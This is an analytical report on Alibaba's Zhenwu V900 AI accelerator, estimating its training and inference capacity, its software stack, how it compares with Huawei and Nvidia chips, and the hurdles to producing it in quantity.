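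The first flagship models that V900s could help train are probably Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, which are planned to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. 李 reports that Qwen 4 was already in training in September. 程 (2026) reports in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max by 20 November, with 2.4 trillion main parameters, as many as Qwen3.8-Max. The V900 was not in mass production by then, so Alibaba must have trained Qwen4-Max almost entirely on other chips.

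Training on this scale takes a lot of memory, fast links and, above all, computing speed. A supernode of about a thousand V900s has enough memory to hold a 10-trillion-parameter model during training, and native FP32 lets the chips store the main copy of the parameters precisely. T-Head describes the chip's computing speed only as "three times the M890".

The estimated 16-bit peak of 1,300 teraFLOPS gives a rough idea of the number of chips such a model needs. Suppose that it uses 4% of its parameters for each token, like Qwen3.8-Max, and trains on 40 trillion tokens (an assumed number). The work comes to

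6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

At 30% utilisation, the training run would take:

| Number of V900s | Time |
|---|---|
| 1,024 (one supernode) | 7.6 years |
| 10,000 | 285 days |
| 100,000 | 28 days |
| 500,000 | 5.7 days |

One supernode can hold the model, but Alibaba would need about a hundred of them to train it in a month. The last row is optimistic, because utilisation usually falls as a cluster grows.

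### Inference in short number formats

T-Head distinguishes between low-precision and ultra-low-precision inference, presumably meaning 8 and 4 bits. The V900's native FP8 and FP4 answer this need directly.

A shorter number format can leave much more memory for users' texts. For the 810E, Alibaba Cloud recommends in its release notes an 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over the 16-bit version when the model runs on a single server. Sixteen 810E chips have 1.54 TB of memory. The 16-bit parameters take up 1.34 TB and leave 0.19 TB for users' texts, while the 8-bit parameters leave 0.87 TB, more than four times as much.

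Customers also need models that someone has already converted and tested. 量子位 reports that by September, T-Head had published 39 such models for its chips on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, and users had downloaded them more than 348,000 times. The models include versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

### Serving AI agents

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a separate program (a "tool") carries it out, and the software adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The context grows because every command and result stays in it. The load is irregular because the agent needs no computing while a tool runs and then suddenly needs a lot. An agent may also divide a task among dozens of sub-agents, which send their requests at once. Alibaba describes the pattern as "unpredictable, high-frequency bursts" of requests.

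Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each of 100 steps adds 2,000 more. The context grows to 220,000 tokens. If the chips reprocessed the whole context at every step, they would process 12.1 million tokens in total, 55 times as many as with a KV cache.

This agent's cache grows to 10.3 GB at 47 KB per token, the figure for Qwen3.8. After loading Qwen3.8-Max in MXFP4, the sixteen V900s from the section on memory have 1.9 TB left, which is enough memory for about 180 such caches, compared with about 70 on sixteen M890s.

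While a tool runs, the operator can keep the cache in the accelerators' memory, but it takes up space that other users need. Moving it to cheaper storage frees that space, and fetching it back over a 400 Gb/s network card takes about 0.2 seconds. Deleting the cache and recalculating it takes longer. For Qwen3.8-Max, recalculation takes 2 × 95 billion × 220,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, excluding attention, or 5 seconds on sixteen V900s at 40% of their estimated peak. Agents therefore benefit from fast networks and storage as well as large memory.

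A larger supernode should help with bursts. If agents send requests independently, the number of requests typically fluctuates by the square root of its average. For a group of 64 chips that handles 400 requests at a time, that is about 20 requests, or 5%. For a group of 1,024 chips that handles 6,400, it is about 80, or 1.25%, so the operator can keep less capacity in reserve. An operator can also send requests to whichever group is free, but each agent is tied to the group that holds its cache. Within a supernode, any chip can read that cache. Neither approach smooths out a burst in which many agents start together, for example at the beginning of the working day.

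### One chip for both training and inference

Alibaba argues that supporting formats from FP32 to FP4 lets one chip do both accurate training and cheap inference. The main advantage is that the owner can move chips between the two. Suppose inference needs 60,000 chips by day but only 20,000 for eight hours at night. The other 40,000 can train models every night, doing as much work as 13,333 chips running around the clock. This schedule works well for smaller jobs but poorly for large training runs, which keep the same chips busy for weeks.

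Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a chip that handles both training and inference. A model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the software adjusts the model's parameters according to the results, which is training, so the work constantly switches between the two. Alibaba Cloud offers reinforcement learning for agents on Bailian, its platform for AI models.

Because the V900 is built for several kinds of work, some of its silicon always sits idle. Circuits for FP32 and BF16 add little to inference in FP4, and a customer who runs small models pays for links that matter mostly to large ones. Huawei avoids part of this waste by designing versions of its Ascend chips with different memory bandwidths. T-Head has announced only one version of the V900, and a single design is cheaper to develop and needs one set of software.

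T-Head can recover some of the waste by dividing a chip among separate jobs. The 810E's software can split one accelerator into as many as eight parts, though its links to other chips do not work in this mode. If a V900 were split the same way, each eighth would have 27 GB of memory, enough for a small model.

### What the M890 already does

Jessie Wu reports that M890 supernodes are in large-scale commercial use and run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. These models include Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, which developers can use through Bailian. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, so T-Head's software can evidently handle a very large model from outside Alibaba.

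Customers can also rent the hardware itself. According to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*, this is the first time Alibaba has sold supernode computing directly through its public cloud, and no other Chinese supernode is available online without a purchase agreement or a preconfigured model. Probably only the servers have to be in Inner Mongolia, since cloud customers can normally connect from elsewhere, although TechRadar interprets the service as limited to users there. Alibaba Cloud planned to add a second site in Zhongwei, Ningxia, in the last quarter of 2026. Alibaba has not published a price for the service, and few benchmarks exist, so outsiders can tell that the M890 runs these models but not how cheaply.

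The number of customers has grown quickly. In May, Caixin Global's *Alibaba expands AI push with model update, new chip* (2026) reported more than 400, including the state-owned operator China Telecom. By September, T-Head counted more than 650, in sectors such as autonomous driving, finance, language models, robotics, energy and manufacturing. That total covers the whole Zhenwu series and counts a company that rents a few 810E chips for a chatbot the same as one that trains models on thousands. T-Head has not broken it down by number of chips or type of work.

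The named cases are more informative:

| Organisation | Work on Zhenwu chips | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Serves Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 on M890 supernodes | Inference |
| Ant Group's inference team | Runs the main frontier models on the 810E and M890 | Inference |
| Xiaohongshu, a social media company | Deploys models that recommend posts | Inference |
| XPeng, a carmaker | Trains models for autonomous driving | Training |
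| Ant Group's Ling Team | Trained language models partly on a chip that is probably the 810E | Training |

There is strong evidence that Zhenwu chips can run inference, including for some of the largest models in China. There is also good evidence that they can train models, but not frontier models, so the V900's role in frontier training is still a plan. Ant's largest model in that work had about 300 billion parameters, and driving models are usually much smaller. In its launch announcements, Alibaba did not name the chips on which it trained Qwen3.8-Max. If M890s had trained a flagship Qwen model, Alibaba would have had strong reason to advertise it.

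### How software turns a model into work for the chip

A developer usually writes a model in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which offers ready-made operations like "multiply these two tables". For each operation, the chip needs a kernel, which divides the work among the arithmetic units. Several layers of software connect the two:

| Layer | What it does | On T-Head's chips |
|---|---|---|
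| Frameworks | Let developers describe, train and run models | Adapted versions of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang |
| Libraries | Supply finished kernels for common operations | acblas for matrix multiplication, PCCL for communication between chips |
| Compiler | Translates new kernels into the chip's own instructions | A T-Head compiler for C++ and for Triton, a language for writing kernels |
| Runtime and driver | Reserve memory and start kernels on the chip | HGGC and the kernel driver |

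Two kernels can give the same result at very different speeds. Attention, for example, compares every token of a text with the others. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one attention head produces a table of 100,000 × 100,000 scores, which takes 20 GB at two bytes per score. A simple kernel writes this table to memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, a widely used alternative, calculates the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory inside the processor, so it doesn't have to write the full table to the slower memory outside.

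A kernel that is fast on an Nvidia chip may be slow on a Zhenwu chip, because the best block size depends on the chip's internal memory and matrix units. T-Head reworked the matrix unit for the V900, so even kernels written for the M890 will probably need retuning.

### T-Head's SAIL software

T-Head's software for the Zhenwu chips is called SAIL. It has to compete with CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its chips, which most AI developers use. TNW's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC* credits CUDA with a 17-year head start and the industry's largest collection of libraries. Huawei open-sourced its own alternative, CANN, in 2025.

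T-Head announced at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that it was making SAIL open source. Developers could download SAIL's development kit, driver, analysis and debugging tools, and documentation from that day, according to 杨 (2026) in *平头哥开源AI软件栈T-Head SAIL 已全面兼容主流AI生态*.

量子位's account from September shows that T-Head is opening SAIL in stages. The projects open by then included the PyTorch adaptation, a tool called sailify for converting source code, Triton support, and kernels for attention and matrix multiplication. T-Head was still working on opening its versions of TensorFlow and JAX (two other frameworks), its own inference engine and the PCCL communication library. Some coverage overstated the release, including 快科技's *平头哥正面硬刚CUDA！真武AI芯片软件栈全面开源* (2026), which describes it as the complete code, from the driver to the tools.

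Access to the source code and hardware information lets a company write a faster kernel itself. The chip manufacturer would need to see the company's algorithm to optimise the kernel, and the company may not want to share it.

#### Moving code from CUDA

How much work a move takes depends on how the customer wrote the software:

- **Models written entirely in PyTorch** need few changes, because T-Head's version of PyTorch sends each operation to T-Head's kernels.
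- **Kernels written in CUDA C++** need recompiling. Alibaba Cloud describes T-Head's compiler as fully compatible with the language. A compatibility library accepts most of the calls that programs make to Nvidia's runtime, and PCCL accepts most calls to NCCL, Nvidia's communication library.
- **Kernels with PTX**, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, are the hardest to move. T-Head's compiler supports only some of these instructions, so developers may have to rewrite the rest.

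Programmers use PTX mainly to get the last bit of speed out of Nvidia's chips, so the fastest kernels tend to be the hardest to move. A program can therefore run correctly on a Zhenwu chip within days and still be slow. T-Head says customers can move an application in about seven days, but this covers only getting it to run correctly, and T-Head has not specified the application's size. 量子位 gives the example of a program that keeps only 30 to 40% of its efficiency after the move, which few businesses would accept.

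XPeng moved its driving models from GPUs to a Zhenwu cluster, used SAIL's analysis tools to find what was slowing down training, and then improved the kernels and the framework. Ant's inference team has the main models running but is still working on low-precision number formats, separating prefill from decode, and balancing the load between experts.

T-Head also keeps its own copies of PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and other projects on GitHub, and has to update them whenever the originals change. Alibaba Cloud's notes for the 810E warn that two newly supported versions of vLLM and SGLang "have not been fully tested". They also list serious faults. One SGLang interface could return wrong answers, and a communication library sometimes froze when handling more than 16,000 tokens across several servers, for reasons T-Head had not yet found. Such faults are common in young software, and T-Head has fixed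 many others, but a freeze wastes a lot of computing time when thousands of chips are training one model. T-Head plans to contribute its changes to the original projects, which would reduce the work of maintaining separate copies.

### How much speed does existing software leave unused?

Alibaba has published two experiments in which its own models optimised software for T-Head's chips.

#### A faster attention kernel for the M890

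The 35-hour test of Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba presented in May, ran on a cloud server with M890s. The model had to speed up an attention kernel in SGLang that processes new tokens against a long cached context, as happens each time an agent receives the result of a tool. It had only the existing kernel, a task description and a program for testing its results. It had no hardware documentation, measurements or sample code for the M890, which it had not encountered in training.

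The model made 1,158 tool calls and tested kernels 432 times without human help, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*. An early version ran at a third of the original kernel's speed, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Stack Completes*. The kernel was 2.6 times as fast as the original after two hours and 5.4 times as fast after five. The final version was ten times as fast on average.

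The original kernel may never have had much tuning for the M890, although Alibaba calls it the "official version" from the chip's manufacturer, T-Head. The Decoder describes it as a reference implementation in Triton, and Triton code can run on chips from several manufacturers. In the same test, models from other companies also made the kernel several times as fast: 7.3 times for GLM 5.1, 5 times for Kimi K2.6 and 3.3 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some models stopped early, so the ranking partly reflects how long each one kept working.

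If the new kernel does the same amount of work as the old one, the old one can't have used more than a tenth of the speed the M890 is capable of on this operation. The gain for a complete system is much smaller, because the other kernels take as long as before. If attention takes a share *s* of the total time, the whole system becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ 10)

times as fast. That is 1.1 times if attention takes 10% of the time, 1.4 times at 30% and 2.2 times at 60%. Agents with long contexts are at the upper end of this range.

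#### Higher throughput on a new chip

Alibaba reported the second experiment at the Apsara Conference in September. Qwen3.8-Max adapted and optimised an inference framework for a new T-Head chip that it had not encountered. The framework had to run Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model with the architecture of the next Qwen generation. 李 reports that throughput for one running copy of the model rose by 96%.

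This result is more useful to a customer because it measures the output of a complete system. The original software reached at most 51% of the speed the chip was capable of, probably because it had had little tuning, as both the chip and the model's architecture were new. Alibaba gave fewer details than for the first experiment. It did not name the chip, which could be a V900 sample or an M890, and the report doesn't say how long the texts were or how much time the work took.

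#### What engineers find in more mature software

T-Head's updates show that the gain depends heavily on how much a kernel has already been optimized. One update for the 810E made a rarely used operation on very large tables up to 230 times as fast, but improved the matrix kernels that language models use constantly by at most 20%. Another, described in Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note*, raised the throughput of two DeepSeek models by 28% on average, mainly through a better attention kernel.

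Software can also get more speed out of better-established chips. According to PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026), the TokenSpeed inference engine set a speed record for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by avoiding unnecessary memory copies, merging kernels, and running the CPU and GPU at the same time.

Early customers may see little or none of the V900's promised threefold gain over the M890 until its software is well tuned. If its first kernels are only 30 to 40% as efficient as well-tuned ones on the M890, the new chip will be 0.9 to 1.2 times as fast as the old one. AI models that write kernels could speed up this tuning, and Xiaohongshu has already built an agent on SAIL's open code to move its models to Zhenwu chips and optimise them.

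## Is the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China?

The V900 has a good chance of being the fastest Chinese-designed AI chip in raw computing speed. It does not have the most memory, and customers can't buy it yet.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu called the V900 "the most powerful AI chip in China today", according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*. T-Head's claim, as reported by Zhang, is narrower: the V900 is the most powerful Chinese AI chip in terms of computing performance. Alibaba Cloud's November statement also limits the claim to Chinese chips and computing performance. Jessie Wu ranks the V900 only against T-Head's own earlier chips.

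"In China" includes the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres, while "Chinese" excludes them. "Computing performance" excludes memory and links. "Today" is the hardest word to defend, because T-Head will not start mass production until the first quarter of 2027. If Wu was counting chips that nobody can buy yet, he also has to count Huawei's Ascend 960DT, which Huawei had announced five days earlier for the same quarter.

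### The rivals

Huawei sells its current generation, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same compute die. The research group Epoch AI describes the 950PR as a chip for prefill, with 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Huawei Cloud scheduled its Ascend 950 service to start on 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

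Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said on 17 September at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai, that the next-generation Ascend 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, whose "DT" stands for decode and training, is three quarters ahead of Huawei's earlier plan (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Its memory is 2.4 times as fast as the Ascend 950's (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026).

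The table gives peak speeds in petaFLOPS and bandwidths in TB/s. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Inter-chip bandwidth | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu V900 | – | – | – | 216 GB | – | 1.2 | Planned for early 2027 |
| Zhenwu M890 | 0.3 or 0.6 | – | – | 144 GB | – | 0.8 | For rent since August 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.74 | No | No | 128 GB | 3.2 | 0.78 | Since 2025 |
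| Ascend 950DT | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 1.68 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | – | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 | 2.2 | Planned for early 2027 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | No | 96 GB | 4.0 | 0.9 | Needs a US licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | No | 141 GB | 4.8 | 0.9 | US approval case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 | 1.8 | US rules forbid export |

The 950DT's speeds come from Huawei's product page, which lists totals for a cabinet of 64 chips. The 910C's memory and link figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 910C's speed is an estimate based on the 370 teraFLOPS that Ant Group listed for a device that is probably a 910B, since the 910C joins two processors of that class. The M890 has two possible speeds because its reported 0.6 petaFLOPS may include sparsity.

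Moore Threads, a Beijing company that designs graphics processors, advertises up to 1 petaFLOPS for its MTT S5000, with 80 GB of memory and 784 GB/s of bandwidth between cards. These specifications put it in the same class as the Ascend 950.

### Memory and links

The 960DT has a third more memory than the V900. The 10-trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 would fit on 19 of them, compared with 25 V900s or 56 950DTs. Still, the V900 has more memory than any Chinese chip in the table that customers can already use.

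No one can rank the V900 for decode until T-Head publishes its memory bandwidth. It would need 9.6 TB/s to match the 960DT's bandwidth. But the V900 has less memory, so 7.2 TB/s would be enough to read all of it in 30 milliseconds, the time the 960DT takes to read its own.

The ranking by link bandwidth depends on whether T-Head's 1.2 TB/s figure for the V900 counts one direction or both. Huawei labels the 950DT's 1.68 TB/s "bidirectional", which normally means the sum of both directions. If T-Head's figure is also a sum, the V900 has 71% of the 950DT's bandwidth. If it counts only one direction, the V900's total is 2.4 TB/s, which is more than the 950DT's and probably more than the 960DT's.

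The V900 is probably not the most powerful AI chip in China. Caixin compares the 810E's interconnect bandwidth of 700 GB/s with the 400 GB/s of Nvidia's A800, and ranks the 810E just below Nvidia's H20. Nvidia adds both directions together, so the comparison is fair only if T-Head does the same.

### Computing speed

T-Head limits its claim to computing performance, so the relevant comparison is with the 960DT's 2 petaFLOPS in FP8. The estimate for the V900, based on "three times the M890", is about 2.7 petaFLOPS, with a range of 1.8 to 3.6. The V900 would be 35% faster than the 960DT at the central estimate and 10% slower at the bottom of the range.

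One can also work backwards. For the V900 to match the 960DT, the M890 must reach

2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 petaFLOPS in FP8,

or 0.33 in 16-bit formats if FP8 runs twice as fast. An M890 with 0.6 petaFLOPS passes easily, while one with 0.3 just misses. Whether T-Head's claim holds against Huawei may therefore come down to whether someone quoted the older chip's speed with sparsity.

The other formats give different margins:

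- **In 16-bit formats**, the V900's range of 0.9 to 1.8 petaFLOPS lies above the 910C and well above the 950DT. If the threefold gain applies in full only to FP4, though, the V900 might reach just 0.67, less than the 910C.
- **In FP4**, the V900 would reach about 5.4 petaFLOPS if it runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, compared with 4 for the 960DT.

If the V900 leads in FP4, it could lose that lead within months. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR has twice the expected FP4 performance. According to Converge Digest, Huawei had planned for the 960 generation to double the 950's speed, which would have meant 4 petaFLOPS in FP4. The 960PR should therefore reach about 8. At the central estimate, the V900 would match that only if it runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, as Nvidia's GB300 does.

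#### Against Nvidia

Because Wu said "in China", the comparison includes Nvidia's chips, and export rules determine which of them count. The United States has required a licence for the H20 since April 2025 and began granting licences that summer. In January 2026 it opened a case-by-case route for selling the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but it still barred sales of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. China has also limited purchases. AP's *How Huawei plans to outperform global tech leaders with less powerful chips* mentions reports that the Chinese government told companies to stop buying some American chips.

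The V900 should be far faster than the H20. It is about a third faster than the H200 at the central estimate and about a tenth slower at the bottom of the range. It also has 1.5 times the H200's memory and supports FP4, which the H200 does not. The B300's 5 petaFLOPS in FP8 is well above the top of the V900's range.

### If only chips on sale count

Customers can't yet buy or rent the V900 or the 960DT. Among the Chinese chips they can get, the fastest depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei's older 910C is about 50% faster than the 950DT, because Huawei designed the newer generation around shorter formats. In FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, the 950DT offers 0.92 petaFLOPS. If the M890 is twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, it would reach 1.2 petaFLOPS if its FP16 figure of 0.6 excludes sparsity, or 0.6 if that figure includes it. T-Head might therefore already have the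 fastest Chinese chip for FP8, even without the V900. An H200 that reaches a Chinese customer legally is faster than all of these chips in both formats.

Figures for unreleased chips also tend to change. The 950DT is a useful warning for anyone comparing the V900 with the 960DT:

| Ascend 950DT | Announced | On Huawei's product page |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |
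| FP8 | 1 petaFLOPS | 0.92 petaFLOPS |
| FP4 | 2 petaFLOPS | 1.78 petaFLOPS |

The product page may describe only one of several versions, but every figure except the memory bandwidth is lower than announced. If the 960DT's FP8 speed also falls by 8%, it will be 1.84 petaFLOPS, barely above the lowest estimate for the V900. Peddie cautions that some of Huawei's new numbers have yet to be confirmed by a datasheet. T-Head's "three times" figure could also fall before the V900 ships.

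### Comparing whole systems

Customers who train or serve large models buy or rent supernodes. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD and the planned V900 supernode are almost the same size, so their totals are easy to compare.

| | 1,024 V900s | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 1,024 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 221 TB | 98 TB |
| Addressable memory | Not published | 256 TB |
| Total inter-chip bandwidth | 1.23 PB/s | 1.72 PB/s |
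| Speed in FP8 | Not published; about 2.8 exaFLOPS by the central estimate | 1 exaFLOPS |
| Power | Not published | About 1.6 MW for 16 cabinets |

The V900 system has 221 TB of memory that its accelerators can read at full speed, more than twice the 98 TB on Huawei's 950DTs. Huawei's figure of 256 TB probably also includes part of the ordinary memory for its general-purpose processors, which comes to as much as 197 TB in 16 cabinets. It is also exactly what a 48-bit address can reach if terabytes are counted in powers of two, so it is more likely a limit on addressing than an amount of installed memory.

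The bandwidth comparison, like the one between single chips, depends on whether T-Head counts one direction or both. If it counts only one, the V900 system has 2.46 PB/s by Huawei's measure, more than Huawei's system. The 1 exaFLOPS figure for Huawei is slightly high, since 16 cabinets at 58.8 petaFLOPS each total 0.94 exaFLOPS.

Huawei should have a larger system by the time Alibaba delivers V900 supernodes. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei designed its Ascend 960 supernode for models with up to 10 trillion parameters, the same upper limit Alibaba has set for its next Qwen models. *Huawei’s newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one version, the 960E, links more than 4,000 processors. If these are 960DTs, 4,000 of them would have 1.15 petabytes of memory and reach 8 exaFLOPS in FP8. That is five times the memory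 of a V900 supernode and nearly three times its estimated speed, though each chip would probably be slower than a V900.

Planned supernodes can also shrink. Converge Digest describes Huawei's earlier plan for an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with more than 520,000 chips in 64 SuperPoDs and 524 exaFLOPS in FP8. That is over 8,000 chips per SuperPoD, but the product page now lists a maximum of 1,024. Alibaba says one cluster can hold 500,000 V900s, which is close to Huawei's planned total. At the central estimate, those V900s would reach 1,350 exaFLOPS, but neither company has shown a cluster of that size.

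Google's TPU 8t systems are much larger than any of these supernodes. Lockwood lists 9,600 chips in one "superpod", with 2 petabytes of memory and 121 exaFLOPS in FP4. That is 12.6 petaFLOPS per chip, about three times the FP4 speed of a 960DT. A V900 supernode would reach about 5.5 exaFLOPS in FP4 if it runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8.

### Can many weaker chips replace fewer strong ones?

Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research argued to the Associated Press that a company can make up for weaker chips by linking many more of them. Huawei has followed this strategy for years. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, about an earlier system with 384 Ascend 910C chips, SemiAnalysis judged that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but that its way of linking them was arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD had on the market. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes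 of 910C chips by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), so customers evidently accept the approach.

Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia by the total effective computing power each produces, which combines chip performance with the number of chips made. By that measure, a company with a slower chip can be ahead if it makes enough of them. If this is the right measure, having the most powerful chip matters less than Alibaba suggests.

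The extra chips use more electricity. A cabinet of 64 950DTs draws about 100 kilowatts for 58.8 petaFLOPS in FP8, or 1.7 kilowatts per petaFLOPS. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s draws about 140 kilowatts for 360 petaFLOPS, or 0.39 kilowatts per petaFLOPS. Huawei's system therefore needs more than four times as much power for the same peak speed. A company with plenty of electricity and few advanced chips may accept this, but one with a fixed power supply would get less than a quarter of the peak computing it could get from Nvidia's system.

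Communication is the other cost. Suppose a developer needs 40 petaFLOPS in FP8, splits every matrix over all the chips, and adds up the partial sums in a ring:

| Chip | Chips needed | Steps per sum | Total data moved, relative to the B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Zhenwu V900 (central estimate) | 15 | 28 | 2 |
| Ascend 960DT | 20 | 38 | 2.7 |
| Ascend 950DT | 44 | 86 | 6.1 |

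The 950DTs move six times as much data as the B300s, but they also have about five times as much total link bandwidth, so sending the data takes only slightly longer. That is why Huawei gives a fairly slow chip such fast links. The larger number of steps is harder to offset, because more bandwidth doesn't shorten the delay at each step. Even with shorter routes than a ring, the 44 Huawei chips will need more coordination than the eight B300s.

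Work that needs little communication between chips is affected much less. If a small group of chips can handle each user's request, an operator can add more groups without making any of them wait for the others. Many weaker chips can therefore replace fewer powerful ones more effectively when serving ordinary models to many people than when training one very large model, which is where Alibaba most needs the V900 to be fast.

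## When will the V900 be made, and in what quantity?

Alibaba plans to start mass production and sales of the V900 in the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than in its May 2026 roadmap. The company has not published a production target. Output will depend on how much advanced silicon, stacked memory and packaging T-Head can buy, and all three are hard for a Chinese company to obtain.

### A schedule brought forward

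| Date of the statement | V900 | J900, its successor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |
| 22 September 2026 | Mass production and sale in the first quarter of 2027 | – |
| 19 November 2026 | First quarter of 2027, together with its supernode | 2028 |

The date was still the same on 26 November, when EconoTimes listed mass production, commercial release and the supernode as the next milestones.

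The memory, inter-chip bandwidth and performance figures did not change when the date moved earlier, so T-Head probably did not simplify the chip to finish it sooner. The date in the May roadmap may have been a cautious estimate. Competition is another likely reason for the earlier date, since Huawei moved its Ascend 960DT forward to the same quarter.

If the J900 is still due in the third quarter of 2028, the gap between the two chips grows from four quarters to six. However, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip*, Bloomberg reports that Alibaba will refresh the series every year, which would put the J900 in early 2028. 凤凰网's *阿里吴泳铭：千问已在自研芯片上训练下一代模型，平头哥GPU加速量产* (2026) reports that Eddie Wu told analysts in November only that the supply chains for both chips were moving towards large-scale production.

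#### Is there enough time?

Before mass production, a chip designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry then needs several months to produce the first samples. If engineers find a serious fault in them, they have to correct the layout and wait for new samples.

TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) reports that Wu expected tape-out and production to begin in the second half of 2026. According to StatementDog's transcript of the same call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), T-Head would instead start developing the chip in that period. The transcript records an interpreter's words, and TechNode's version is more plausible.

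Neither source names the chip, but it was most likely the V900. The M890 was already in use by then, and in November Wu described the M890, V900 and J900 as three generations, which makes the V900 the second.

A tape-out in July would leave six to nine months before production starts. That is enough if the first samples work, but leaves little time to revise the chip and try again if they don't. An autumn tape-out would make a first-quarter start very hard to achieve. Production in the first quarter is therefore more likely to be in small commercial batches than in large volumes.

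### What mass production needs

A foundry prints many copies of a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, on a round wafer 300 millimetres across. Large AI chips use dies of around 800 square millimetres, close to the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once. About 64 of these dies fit on a wafer, and the yield is the share of them that work.

Assuming each V900 has two dies of this size, 500,000 chips would need a million working dies. That would take about 26,000 wafers at a yield of 60%, or 52,000 at 30%.

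The most advanced foundries print the finest details with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Chinese foundries use older machines that work with 193-nanometre light, and they print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, which reduces the number of wafers a foundry can process, and can be slightly misaligned, which reduces the yield. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst whom Zhang interviewed, names lithography machines and chip design software as China's main remaining bottlenecks.

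The next step is packaging. A stack of HBM typically has 1,024 data connections, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. The packaging company therefore mounts the processor and the memory on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring. If one part does not bond properly, the company may have to discard the whole package.

A package with two dies and six memory stacks has eight parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of the packages work, compared with 78% if each succeeds 97% of the time. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics offer advanced packaging, but Alibaba has not said who will package the V900.

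### Who makes Zhenwu chips?

Alibaba has not named the foundry for any of the three Zhenwu chips, and Bloomberg's report does not establish SMIC's role. devtake's anonymous blog post *Alibaba's new Zhenwu M890 chip is 3x faster* says the "working assumption" is that the M890 uses SMIC's equivalent of a 7-nanometre process, but it gives no evidence.

Wu's remarks suggest that a Chinese foundry will make the V900. In StatementDog's transcript, Wu's interpreter calls T-Head's chips "domestically manufactured". In March, Wu had said that domestic chips were still behind foreign ones in manufacturing process, according to a translation by The Low Down (2026), a site run by the consultancy Momentum Works. Neither remark is conclusive, because the Chinese word for "domestic" can also describe a chip designed in China but made elsewhere.

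The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Alibaba was testing an AI chip from a Chinese manufacturer, whereas TSMC had made an earlier one. The report did not identify the new chip as a Zhenwu.

#### Why TSMC is largely closed to Alibaba

US export rules apply to TSMC because it uses American equipment and software. Under rules from October 2023, officials multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The estimated 16-bit speeds from the comparison with the M890 give these scores:

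| Chip | Estimated 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | 100 to 200 | 1,600 to 3,200 |
| Zhenwu M890 | 300 to 600 | 4,800 to 9,600 |
| Zhenwu V900 | 900 to 1,800 | 14,400 to 28,800 |

TSMC could probably have made the 810E under this limit, although a second test covers chips that are fast for their size. The V900 scores at least three times the limit.

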